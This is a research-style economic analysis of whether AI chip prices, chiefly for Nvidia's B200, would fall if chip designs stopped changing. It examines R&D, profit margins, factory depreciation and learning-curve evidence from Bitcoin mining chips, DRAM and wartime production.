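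The processor is one of the cheaper parts of a B200. Epoch AI assumes TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer. A wafer yields about 38 working dies, so each costs about $450, and the two in a B200 cost about $900. If a finished package fails its test, the processor and memory inside it are lost, which adds between $420 and $1,700 to the cost of each working chip. Packaging yields for this generation were low at first but have improved, so experience has already lowered the cost. Even if no packages failed, the B200's production cost would fall by only 16%, and its price by 3% if Nvidia passed the saving on.

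Memory's share of the production cost is growing. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. The H100 has 80 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and its successor, the B300, has 288 GB. A settled design would stop the growth in memory per chip, but it wouldn't by itself make a gigabyte cheaper.

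The 71% for profit is probably too high for Nvidia's business as a whole, because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, which are likely to earn lower margins. Its company-wide gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026, and operating profit was 66% of revenue. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the following quarter, to 25 October. It expects 71% to 72% for the quarter after that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

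### What an end to R&D would save

Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on R&D in the quarter to July 2026, or 7.3% of its $96.2 billion revenue. If that spending stopped and customers received the whole saving, prices would fall by 7.3%, and a dollar would buy 1.08 times as many chips. Cotra used a multiplier of 2 for this effect.

Cotra's multiplier covered R&D across the whole industry, including Nvidia's suppliers. The suppliers recover their research costs through the prices they charge Nvidia, so those costs are already part of the $6,400. Even if all of that money went to research and none to manufacturing, R&D would account for only 27% of the B200's price, and removing it would lower the price by a factor of 1.4. The same calculation with Nvidia's company-wide figures gives a factor of 1.5. At today's profit margins, removing R&D therefore cannot lower the price by a factor of 2, however the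 suppliers divide their spending. If they spend a tenth of their revenue on R&D, which is only a guess, the factor for the whole chain is about 1.1.

Nvidia's R&D spending fell from 9.2% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025 to about 7.3% a year later, even though chip design hadn't settled. R&D spending rose by 64% over that year, but revenue rose by 106%. If longer-lived chips halved Nvidia's revenue and it kept spending the same amount on R&D, the share would double to about 15%.

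Profit is a much larger part of the price. But R&D is paid for out of the gross margin, so a price equal to production cost already leaves nothing for research. The saving from ending R&D can't be added on top. The possible prices for a B200 are:

| What the price covers | Price | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as now | $32,000 | 1 |
| Everything except R&D | $29,650 | 1.1 |
| Production, R&D and administration, with no profit | $9,200 | 3.5 |
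| Production and administration | $6,850 | 4.7 |
| Production only | $6,400 | 5 |

With the company-wide gross margin of 75%, the last figure would be 4 instead of 5.

R&D has more effect on the price when profits are low. If the price included no profit, ending research would cut it from $9,200 to $6,850, a factor of 1.3. For ending research to halve that no-profit price, suppliers would have to be spending about 35% of their revenue on research, several times the share TSMC spends.

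No company would invest for long without a profit, so the bottom rows of the table are limits rather than forecasts. The price Google pays for its TPUs is a more realistic guide to what a buyer with more bargaining power would pay. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom, a chip company, does the detailed physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v7, in production since the second half of 2025, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. Broadcom's gross margin on these chips is around 60%. At that margin a B200 would sell for $16,000, half the assumed price. This comparison overstates the saving, because Google also pays its own designers, but the lower margin is one reason Google gets more computing per dollar than Nvidia's customers do.

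So a twofold fall in price is plausible, but it would come from a lower margin rather than from spreading R&D costs. Cotra's list has no multiplier for this effect, although it could be worth more than any of the three savings Cotra included. A lower margin also requires rivals, whereas a company with a settled design can stop paying for research even without them.

### The cost of designing one chip

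A company's total R&D budget shows how much research adds to the cost of its average chip, but not what a smaller company would have to spend to enter the market. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* assumes a round $500 million for designing a custom chip. One generation of Nvidia's products surely costs more to design. An upper limit for Nvidia is its entire R&D budget, about $28 billion a year at the rate of the quarter to July 2026.

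| Chips sold | Cost per chip of a $500 million design | Cost per chip of $28 billion in R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $2.8 million |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $280,000 |
| 5 million | $100 | $5,600 |

Five million is the upper end of the range that Epoch AI assumed for total shipments of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. At that volume, a $500 million design adds $100, or 0.3%, to the price of a $32,000 chip, and selling twice as many would reduce that to $50. The $5,600 is well above the $2,350 in the price breakdown because Nvidia's yearly revenue, at the mid-2026 rate, equals the price of 12 million B200s rather than five million. The research budget also covers networking, software and chips for games and cars.

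For a small maker, whether a chip is worth designing can depend on how long it stays in production. If a company needs 100,000 chips a year and each new design costs $500 million, the design cost is $5,000 per chip with a new design every year, but only $1,000 if it keeps the same design for five years. Google already has enough volume to spread that cost much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough to bring the cost of a $500 million design down to $625 per chip in three months. A settled design would therefore save Nvidia's customers little on Nvidia's own research, but it might have a larger effect by letting more companies compete with Nvidia.

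### When the factory is paid off

TSMC receives about $2,200 for each working B200: $900 for the processor, $1,100 for packaging and roughly $200 for processors lost in failed packages. In the third quarter of 2026, production costs were 33.6% of TSMC's revenue and operating expenses, which include R&D, were 7.8% (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). Operating profit was 58.7%. If those averages hold for the wafers in a B200, a $17,000 wafer costs $5,700 to produce, covers $1,300 of R&D and overheads, and earns TSMC about $10,000. Ending all of TSMC's research would therefore lower the price of a wafer by less than 8%.

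Factories and machines are a different kind of fixed cost. TSMC buys them in advance, then charges part of the purchase price to each year's output as depreciation. Once those charges add up to the full purchase price, the machine can keep working with no further depreciation. If TSMC writes off a machine over five years, wafers made from 2035 on equipment installed in 2030 would carry no depreciation for that equipment.

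If depreciation makes up half the cost of producing a wafer, that cost falls from $5,700 to about $2,850 once the equipment is paid off, apart from any extra maintenance on old machines. If TSMC passed on the full saving, the price of a wafer would drop by 17%, to about $14,150, and the processor in a B200 would cost $750 instead of $900. Even if depreciation were the whole production cost, and packaging equipment were paid off too, the saving would be at most $750 per chip, or 2% of its price.

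TSMC's results suggest that older processes are cheaper to run. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 66.4% in the third because it shipped more chips made with its new 2 nm process, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports. The new process brought in 8% of wafer revenue. If margins on everything else stayed the same, 2 nm earned a margin of about 51%, so a dollar of 2 nm sales cost about 49 cents to produce, compared with 32 cents for older processes. This rough estimate combines depreciation with the cost of a new process's low yields, but both costs should shrink if a process stays in use.

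TSMC's margins have risen over a longer period. TSMC (2025) reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025, and the margin was seven percentage points higher a year later. Operating profit rose from 46% of revenue in 2024 to 51% in 2025, according to TSMC, and then to 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Whatever the reasons, TSMC's prices have risen relative to its costs.

Depreciation can also make production more expensive if demand falls. In the same example, a factory that loses half its orders before its machines are paid off spreads the same depreciation over half as many wafers, and the cost of each rises from $5,700 to about $8,600. TSMC is at particular risk because it is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of its usual four or five, and plans to spend $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026.

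A fall in orders for AI chips would hurt packaging lines and memory factories much more than processor lines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's capacity for advanced processors, but 87% of its capacity for the type of packaging AI chips need and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. TSMC could fill spare processor lines with chips for phones and other products, but the packaging lines and memory factories would have few other customers. If AI chips lasted longer and orders fell, packaging and memory could therefore become more expensive until the equipment was paid off.

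The $2,900 for memory also includes its makers' profit. If half of that price were gross profit, selling the memory at production cost would cut the cost of a B200 by about $1,800, counting the memory lost in failed packages. That is 6% of today's selling price, but 28% of what Nvidia pays to have the chip made. Suppliers' profits therefore matter little to buyers while Nvidia keeps most of the selling price, but they would matter much more if Nvidia's share shrank.

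### The case that competition would follow

The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that chipmaking monopolies last only as long as chips keep improving. Almost any country can acquire technology that is about ten years old, because the trade secrets have leaked, the equipment is for sale and experienced engineers are available to hire. China, for example, leads the world in making older chips but can't yet make the most advanced ones. If the most advanced chips stopped changing, other makers would catch up in about ten years and prices would fall.

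By that reasoning, a design that settled in 2030 would face full competition only in 2040, too late for the 2035 training run. The ten-year rule is also untested for processes that depend on extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines only around 2019, so none of those processes is ten years old yet. The rule comes from older technology that didn't need them.

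The larger weakness is that the argument is mainly about manufacturing, while most of the profit is in design. At its average margin, TSMC earns about $1,300 in operating profit on each B200, so competition that removed all of it would lower the chip's price by 4%. Nvidia's profit of $22,800 is more than 17 times as large, and it depends on competition between chip designers, most of whom already use the same factories.

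Rival designers can start now instead of waiting ten years, and high margins give them a reason to. Live in the Future puts Nvidia's gross profit at about $28,500 per B200 and counts eight companies that are designing their own chips for inference, the running of trained models. At that figure, a company could recover $500 million in design costs by replacing about 17,500 B200s, if its own chip did the same work and cost the same to make. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers.

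So far, though, Nvidia has kept its margin. It reported an adjusted gross margin of 75.5% for the year to January 2025 and 71.3% for the following year. About two points of that drop came from a charge for chips designed for China that US export rules stopped it from selling. By mid-2026 the margin was back at 75%.

The margin on Nvidia's older chips did not shrink much with age either. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the gross margin on the H100 above 85% in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, cost about $3,480 to make, while the H100 and H200 sold for $25,600 on average, which implies a margin of 86% on the H200. By then the H100 had been on sale for nearly three years and Nvidia was selling its successor. Three years is short compared with the essay's ten, and chips were scarce, but the age of the design was not enough to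 bring the price close to production cost.

### What could keep prices high

Nvidia's software gives customers a reason to stay even if another chip is cheaper. According to williamdavid's *The AI Hardware Primer*, developers have written their programs for it over many years, and rivals have spent years trying to overcome the resulting switching cost. This advantage might shrink if chip designs settled, because rivals would no longer have to match software that changes with every new chip. The largest buyers can also afford to rewrite their programs, as Google has done for its TPUs. Smaller customers would probably pay Nvidia's margin for longer.

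ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines affects who can make chips more than what each chip costs. Chip buyers pay for the machines through depreciation, which accounts for at most about $750 of a B200's price. But a company that wanted to compete with TSMC would have to buy from ASML or wait for someone else to reproduce one of the most complex machines in the industry.

Memory is a more immediate obstacle, because a rival designer with an excellent chip still needs it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 58.5% of the packaging capacity in 2025. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four large US designers spent about $53 billion on chip components in all of 2025. Nvidia's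 commitments may cover more than chip components, but they are large enough to leave little for a newcomer.

A shortage can also move profit from one company to another without lowering the price. Suppose competition forced designers to accept small margins, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make memory for only a limited number of chips. Buyers who valued a B200 at $32,000 would still bid against each other for it, and memory makers could raise their prices until they collected most of what Nvidia had earned. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the most significant in 25 years in the industry. New factories would eventually close such a gap, and a settled design might make them a safer investment because their product would stay in demand longer. But with only three suppliers, each has a reason not to build so much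 that its own prices collapse.

Export controls hinder China, the essay's example of a country catching up. The United States and several allies restrict sales to China of extreme ultraviolet machines, high-bandwidth memory and advanced processors. Huawei's AI chips were about 6% of the world total in 2025. The controls may encourage Chinese companies to develop their own machines and memory, and catching up would be easier if the rest of the world stopped advancing. Even then, American developers would benefit only if their government allowed them to buy Chinese chips, or if Chinese competition in other countries forced Nvidia to lower its prices everywhere.

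## Statistical studies of how cost falls as production grows

Even under strong competition, a chip can't sell for long below the cost of making it, but that cost may fall as the maker gains experience. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described this effect in a 1936 study of the cost of building airplanes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not gains from new designs. His study is therefore a close match for a chip whose design has settled.

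### Wright's law

In its usual form, Wright's law is:

cost of the nth unit = C × n^(−b)

Here C is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so every doubling of total production lowers the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. Engineers still plan with this formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion power plants.

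At a steady rate of output, the savings come more and more slowly, because each doubling of total production takes as many units as have already been made. A factory that makes a million chips a year gets its first 20% saving by the end of its second year, the next two years later, and the one after that four years later.

| Learning rate | Growth in total production that halves the cost | Growth that cuts the cost to an eighth |
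|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 times | about 870,000 times |
| 20% | 8.6 times | about 640 times |
| 28% | 4.3 times | about 80 times |

Cotra expected a settled design to bring an eightfold saving, though not from learning alone. At a 20% learning rate, matching that saving through learning alone would take 9.3 doublings of cumulative production, to about 640 times the production to date.

Suppose a design settles after makers have produced five million chips, and they then make 2.5 million a year to replace a fleet of 20 million every eight years. Halving the production cost would take another 38 million chips, or about 15 years, and an eightfold fall would take more than a thousand years. If demand grew fast enough to double total production every two years, the first halving would take about six years and the eightfold fall about 19. In both cases, cost would fall much more slowly than in Cotra's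 overall trend of one halving every 2.5 years.

### Learning rates in chip factories

For a long time, the standard figure for chips was 28%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced it through two government reports to data for 1964 to 1975 in a Morgan Stanley newsletter. Those data were average prices rather than costs. A new memory chip often starts with one seller and ends up with as many as 20 competitors, so its price would probably fall even if manufacturers learned nothing.

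Irwin and Klenow used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 companies that sold DRAM, the main working memory of computers, between 1974 and 1992. (High-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM.) They had no figures for each company's costs, so they inferred them from market shares. All the companies sold at about the same price, and in their model a company with a larger share must have lower costs. Across seven generations of chips, they found learning rates between 10% and 27%, averaging 20%.

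A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. But its rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so it still learned more from their production than from its own.

Experience with one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. This is good evidence for Heim's claim, because it suggests that a factory loses much of its experience when it switches to a new design. At a 20% learning rate and steady output, a design that stays in production for eight years instead of two doubles its cumulative output two more times, and its last chip costs 36% less to make. For the B200, that would be about $2,300 of the $6,400 production cost, or 7% of the assumed selling price. However, switching to a new AI chip probably loses less experience than switching to a new memory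 chip did, because the AI chip can use a manufacturing process that TSMC already knows well.

Applying an average learning rate to the later years of a long production run is also risky. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM makers, found that learning was faster early in a chip's life. It also found less learning overall after accounting for each company's other products.

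For processors, the estimates vary much more. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of around 22%. It uses 17,089 survey responses from companies that design chips and buy wafers from contract manufacturers, covering 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of such wafers worldwide. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) reports that the same team had earlier estimated only 3.4% for a manufacturer's experience with one process, or 4.7% if experience with its other processes also counted. At 3.4%, halving the cost would take 20 doublings, or about a million times the production to date.

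Much of the difference seems to depend on how the model treats learning across borders. Goldberg and colleagues find much less learning when they leave out what manufacturers gain from production in other countries. They warn that this international effect may include better equipment and deliberate transfers of technology. If chips settled because equipment had stopped improving, the part of the 22% that came from better equipment would disappear. Another weakness is that the data identify only the country where a wafer was made, so the model treats each country as a single manufacturer.

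### Separating experience from time

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that more production lowers costs. Better machines, new materials or ideas from other industries could also lower them, and these arrive over time however many chips a factory makes. In most industries, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting cost on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The study fitted each formula to the early years of a series, used it to forecast the later years and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, was nearly as accurate. A formula based only on yearly output, representing pure economies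 of scale, was slightly less accurate over short periods. The formula that combined time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the study dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs about equally well because production in nearly every industry grew exponentially. If cost falls by a steady percentage each year and total production rises by a steady percentage each year, cost must also fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose total production doubles every two years while outside inventions lower the cost by 10.6% a year. A plot of cost against total production will show a 20% learning rate, even if production experience did nothing to lower the cost.

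The two laws give different forecasts once output stops growing, as it might for a settled design. If yearly output in this example levelled off, Wright's law would predict a 36% fall in cost over the next ten years, and Moore's law a 67% fall. If the yearly gains had come from new designs, the cost of a settled one might not fall at all. Nagy and colleagues say that their database doesn't contain enough cases without exponential growth to show which law is right. Comparing the two laws' errors doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

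Lower prices can also increase production by bringing in more buyers. Suppose there is no learning, but outside inventions cut the cost and price of a product by 10% a year. Suppose also that each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.8%, the figure Irwin and Klenow assumed for memory, and that the market would grow by 10% a year anyway. Sales then grow by 33% a year, and an analyst would measure a learning rate of about 23%. This looks like a typical learning curve for chips, even though the lower prices caused the extra production.

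Irwin and Klenow tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time by adding a time trend to their model. The average learning rate hardly changed, at 18%, but the estimates for individual chips became unstable. The rate fell from 18% to 1.3% for the one-megabit chip and rose from 19% to 32% for the four-megabit chip. They probably could not separate the two effects with this data, because the chips were consecutive generations of the same product and factories are unlikely to have learned almost nothing from one and a great deal from the other.

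#### Evidence from wartime production

The best test comes from American military production during the Second World War, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). The government ordered what the armed forces needed, largely regardless of cost, so lower costs weren't the main reason for higher output. Orders also rose steeply and then fell, which made the effect of experience easier to separate from the effect of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

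Wartime products also resemble chips whose design has settled, because factories mostly built them without changing the design. The Boeing B-17 bomber, for instance, changed little after the first 134 of nearly 7,000 were built.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much from a trend over time. The learning rates below follow from their estimates.

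| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 6.6% | 3.7% | 40% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. The result depends partly on guesses about how much experience factories had before the war, but they found that no plausible guess raised time's share above about 70%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience on them is not statistically significant once the model includes time.

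Experience in these data means anything that grew with production of a particular product. That could include research or new machinery as well as practice. Other work on wartime factories suggests that machinery helped lower costs. Lafond and colleagues cite a detailed analysis of Boeing's Seattle plant that found productivity stopped rising when B-17 production slowed, but they didn't find the same pattern in their own, much larger collection of data.

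Once time and experience were accounted for, output in a given month had almost no effect on cost. This is evidence against large economies of scale, which were part of one of Cotra's factors of 2. But the result may not apply to chip factories, because their fixed costs are high. A new one costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024).

If experience accounted for half of a measured 20% learning rate, the true rate would be about 11%, and cumulative production would have to reach 74 times its current level, instead of 8.6 times, to halve the cost. The other half of the measured rate might not disappear when chip design settled. General advances such as better factory software would continue, but advances in chipmaking equipment might not.

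#### How wrong the forecasts can be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far forecasts based on past trends usually miss. They treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by an average percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They then made more than 6,000 forecasts of years for which they already knew the result. The expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew roughly in proportion to:

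T + T²/m

T is how many years ahead the forecast is for, and m is how many years of past changes it uses. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from errors in estimating the trend.

In their data, the price of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over almost four decades. Their method, applied at the end of that series, would forecast a 12-fold fall in price over the next five years, with about a two-in-three chance of a fall between 6-fold and 26-fold, and a chance of one in a thousand or less of no fall. Yet the cost of making a transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm process, as Milind Shah of Google found. The comparison is loose, because a manufacturing cost isn't a selling price, but it suggests that a forecast can be much less certain than it looks, even after four decades of steady progress. A settled chip design would also break the trend.

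### What a settled design could still save

In chip factories, much of the learning is in raising yield. Irwin and Klenow report that as many as 90% of the first units of a new memory chip could be faulty, and that experience could bring this below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth, the same reduction as nearly ten doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate. The high learning rates of the past may therefore depend on how low yields were at the start.

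Yield can't exceed 100%, so improving it from 80% can cut the cost per working chip by at most a factor of 1.25, or 20%. A 20% learning rate would deliver the same reduction in one doubling of cumulative production. Getting the second doubling's reduction from yield as well would require a yield of 125%.

The B200's production costs give a rough limit on how much better yields could save. Suppose the processor and the memory both have yields of 80%, and all their makers reach 100% and pass on the saving. The processor would then cost $720 instead of $900, and the memory $2,320 instead of $2,900. If no packages failed either, the $1,000 for lost parts would disappear. The cost of making the chip would fall from $6,400 to $4,640, a factor of 1.4. The $1,760 saved is 5.5% of the $32,000 selling price.

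Other costs have no such obvious limit. A factory can process more wafers per hour on the same machines, reduce breakdowns, shorten tests and waste less material. It may also simplify the process. Goldberg and colleagues explain that each extra mask, the stencil for one layer of the pattern, adds further steps to print, etch and coat the wafer. A maker that produced the same chip with fewer masks would save the cost of those steps, though any change to a working process risks lowering its yield.

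The 22% learning rate from Goldberg and colleagues is probably a better guide to these savings than the estimates for memory chips, because their survey recorded the price of a whole wafer, regardless of how many chips on it worked. At TSMC's average margin, a $17,000 wafer costs about $5,700 to make. If TSMC has already run a process at steady output for four years, the next doubling of cumulative output would take another four years and save about $1,250 per wafer. The doubling after that would take eight years and save about $980. If TSMC passed on both savings, the price of a wafer would fall by 13% over 12 years, and the processor in a B200 would cost about $120 less.

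TSMC gets most of its experience with a process from making phone chips and other products, so it would keep learning even if orders for AI chips fell. But settling on one AI chip design would do little to speed up that learning unless other customers also stayed on the same process.

Some costs may not fall with experience. Factories need electricity and raw materials, and Farmer and Lafond point out that coal, adjusted for inflation, cost about the same when they wrote as in 1890. As other costs fall, these inputs make up a larger share of the total, and each further doubling of cumulative production saves less than Wright's law predicts.

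Memory offers more room for savings than the processor because it makes up about half of the B200's production cost. Experience in making it depends almost entirely on demand for AI chips. At a 20% learning rate, the first doubling of cumulative production would save $580 per B200 if memory makers passed the saving on, nearly five times what 12 years of steady production would save on the processor. Higher yield could account for all of that first saving if the yield is now 80%, but later savings would have to come from making each wafer and stack more cheaply.

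## Case histories: Bitcoin mining chips, memory and older process nodes

Three kinds of chip have already met some of the conditions for settling. Bitcoin mining chips all compute one fixed function, memory makers sell a standard product, and many factories still make chips on process nodes more than ten years old. If Heim's pattern holds generally, these chips should have got better first and cheaper afterwards.

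### Bitcoin miners

A Bitcoin miner is a box of custom chips that applies a function called SHA-256 to slightly different inputs until one result is low enough to earn new bitcoins. (*Transformative AI and Compute* mistakenly names SHA-1, an older function.) Each attempt is a hash, and makers state a miner's speed in TH/s, or trillions of hashes per second. The function has not changed since Bitcoin began in 2009, so the design of mining chips should be much more likely to settle than that of AI chips.

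Makers announced the first custom mining chips in 2012 and delivered them in 2013, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin electricity consumption*. The first miner to use them, the Avalon-1, used 9,090 joules per trillion hashes, according to Digital Mining Solutions' *Efficiency Trends in Bitcoin Mining*. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) shows energy efficiency improving 100-fold between January 2013 and December 2015, as chips moved from a 110 nm process to 16 nm. That is a doubling about every five months. That pace couldn't last, because the designers had started with an old process and were catching up on about a decade of manufacturing progress. Once they reached one of the newest processes, they had to wait for new ones, like other chip designers.

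Efficiency gains then slowed. Glassnode, which publishes Bitcoin data, lists mining machines that used 98 joules per trillion hashes in February 2017, 29.5 in May 2020 and 9.5 in January 2026. Energy per hash halved every 1.9 years up to 2020 and every 3.5 years after that. The newest machine is water-cooled, which helps its efficiency. Among air-cooled models alone, energy per hash has recently halved about every four years.

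The price of mining speed also fell. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) describes miners shipped in December 2013 that cost $6,000 and delivered about 0.5 TH/s, or $12,000 per TH/s. By 2019 Canaan, which makes Avalon miners, charged about $19 per TH/s. Most of the fall came in the years when the chips were improving fastest.

For later years, Canaan's annual reports give the average selling price and average cost of the machines it sold. The figures for 2019 to 2021 are converted from yuan.

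| Year | Price per TH/s | Cost per TH/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $19 | $24 |
| 2020 | $9 | $22 |
| 2021 | $34 | $14 |
| 2023 | $8.90 | $16 |
| 2024 | $8.20 | $13 |
| 2025 | $11.00 | $10 |

The cost fell by about 14% a year between 2019 and 2025, but nearly all of the fall came from new designs. Canaan reports a cost of $15 per TH/s for its A13 series in 2023 and $14 in both 2024 and 2025. The cost of its A15 series fell somewhat more, from $12 to $10 in a year. Canaan may have built some of these machines well before it sold them, so the figures are only a rough guide to production costs. Still, they show little sign of a large saving from making the same design for longer.

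The price of Canaan's A13 series fell from $10.70 per TH/s in 2023 to $4.00 in 2025, much faster than its cost. By then Canaan was selling these machines for less than a third of what they had cost to make, because better ones were available. Like the H100's price drop, this is weak evidence for Heim's claim.

#### How far prices followed bitcoin

In 2021 the cost of a TH/s fell by about 40%, but its price more than tripled because bitcoin had become much more valuable. After bitcoin fell in 2018, Canaan's new A9 machines sold for less than the two series before them, even though they were much faster. Canaan says its selling prices depend mainly on the price of bitcoin and the expected returns from mining.

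The most recent fall shows the same effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Canaan sold 2.5 million TH/s of mining equipment, and its product revenue was $13.6 million (Canaan, 2026). That is no more than $5.40 per TH/s, about half the 2025 average, although the company had kept production costs "relatively stable". Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 in October 2025 to $58,686 on 25 November 2026 (Basis Desk, *Cango Schedules Q3 2026 Financial Results*, 2026). Canaan's managers said that unsold stock across the industry also intensified price competition (call transcript, StatementDog, *Canaan Inc (CAN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

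Miner prices don't follow bitcoin's price exactly. Bitcoin's average price more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but Canaan's price per TH/s fell slightly. The Bitcoin network pays out a set number of new coins a day and divides them in proportion to speed, so each TH/s earns less as other owners add machines. In April 2024 the network also halved the payout, as it does about every four years. Volatility makes a miner more valuable, because its owner can switch it off when it loses money and back on when the price recovers. *Pricing ASICs for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) calculates that a miner bought in June 2019 could have cost 16% more if bitcoin had been as volatile as at its historical peak.

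#### Why designs kept changing

Although the function is fixed, Canaan sold machines from the A12, A13, A14 and A15 series between 2020 and 2025, and by 2026 it was selling the A16. Electricity explains much of this turnover, because it costs enough to make efficiency worth paying for. The A15 Pro uses 16.7 joules per trillion hashes, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Hardware Comparison*. At the $0.043 per kilowatt-hour that Canaan pays, a year of electricity costs about $6.30 for each trillion hashes per second (TH/s), more than half the average price per TH/s of an A15 machine in 2025. Even if a 2017 miner were free, its owner would spend about $37 a year on electricity per TH/s, ten times as much as with the most efficient machine of 2026.

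New designs cost relatively little to develop. Canaan spent $63 million on R&D in 2025, or about $1.80 for each TH/s it sold. Ending that spending would have saved customers at most 16% of the price. Canaan would also have fallen behind its competitors, a small group of mostly Chinese designers.

Mining machines may now be lasting a little longer. In early 2026 Canaan raised the useful life it assumes for mining equipment from 1.5 years to 2, which lowers the yearly depreciation on a machine by a quarter. This fits Cotra's argument that slower improvement would save on the purchase price, but an accounting estimate is weak evidence, and two years is still short.

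### Memory

Computer makers can buy DRAM from several suppliers because it follows published standards such as DDR4 and DDR5. The standards specify how a memory chip connects to the rest of a computer, but not how it works inside, so each supplier has kept redesigning its chips to fit more data on a wafer.

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that the price fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, or 36% a year, in its longer dataset. From 2010 onwards, it fell by only 15% a year in that dataset and 12% in another. Over ten years, memory becomes 87 times cheaper if its price falls 36% a year, but only five times cheaper at 15%. AI Impacts suggests that denser chips caused the earlier fall, though it did not test this. If so, the slowdown is evidence against Heim's claim, because savings from a maturing product did not make up for slower technical progress,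 even though memory makers had standard products and huge volumes.

Prices also rose and fell sharply within a single memory standard. In Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?*, one buyer's receipts show DDR4 memory of the same speed at $5.94 per gigabyte in December 2016, $10.31 two years later and $3.56 in September 2020. A forecast of steadily falling prices could be badly wrong for several years even if it got the long-run trend right.

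For a time DDR4 memory got cheaper, as a settled product should. Its price per gigabyte fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025, while computers were moving to DDR5. But the industry had too much stock for part of that period, so lower costs don't explain the whole fall.

#### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices then rose again. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That chip holds two gigabytes, so the price per gigabyte rose from $4.35 to $24. The buyer on Battlepenguin had paid between $14.50 and $35 per gigabyte in 2009, but those were shop prices for finished modules.

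Figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported by TechRadar, show that higher prices caused nearly all of the increase in sales. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but makers shipped only about 4% more memory. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Nothing suggests that the cost of making memory rose that much, and Samsung, the largest supplier, reported a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion for the quarter.

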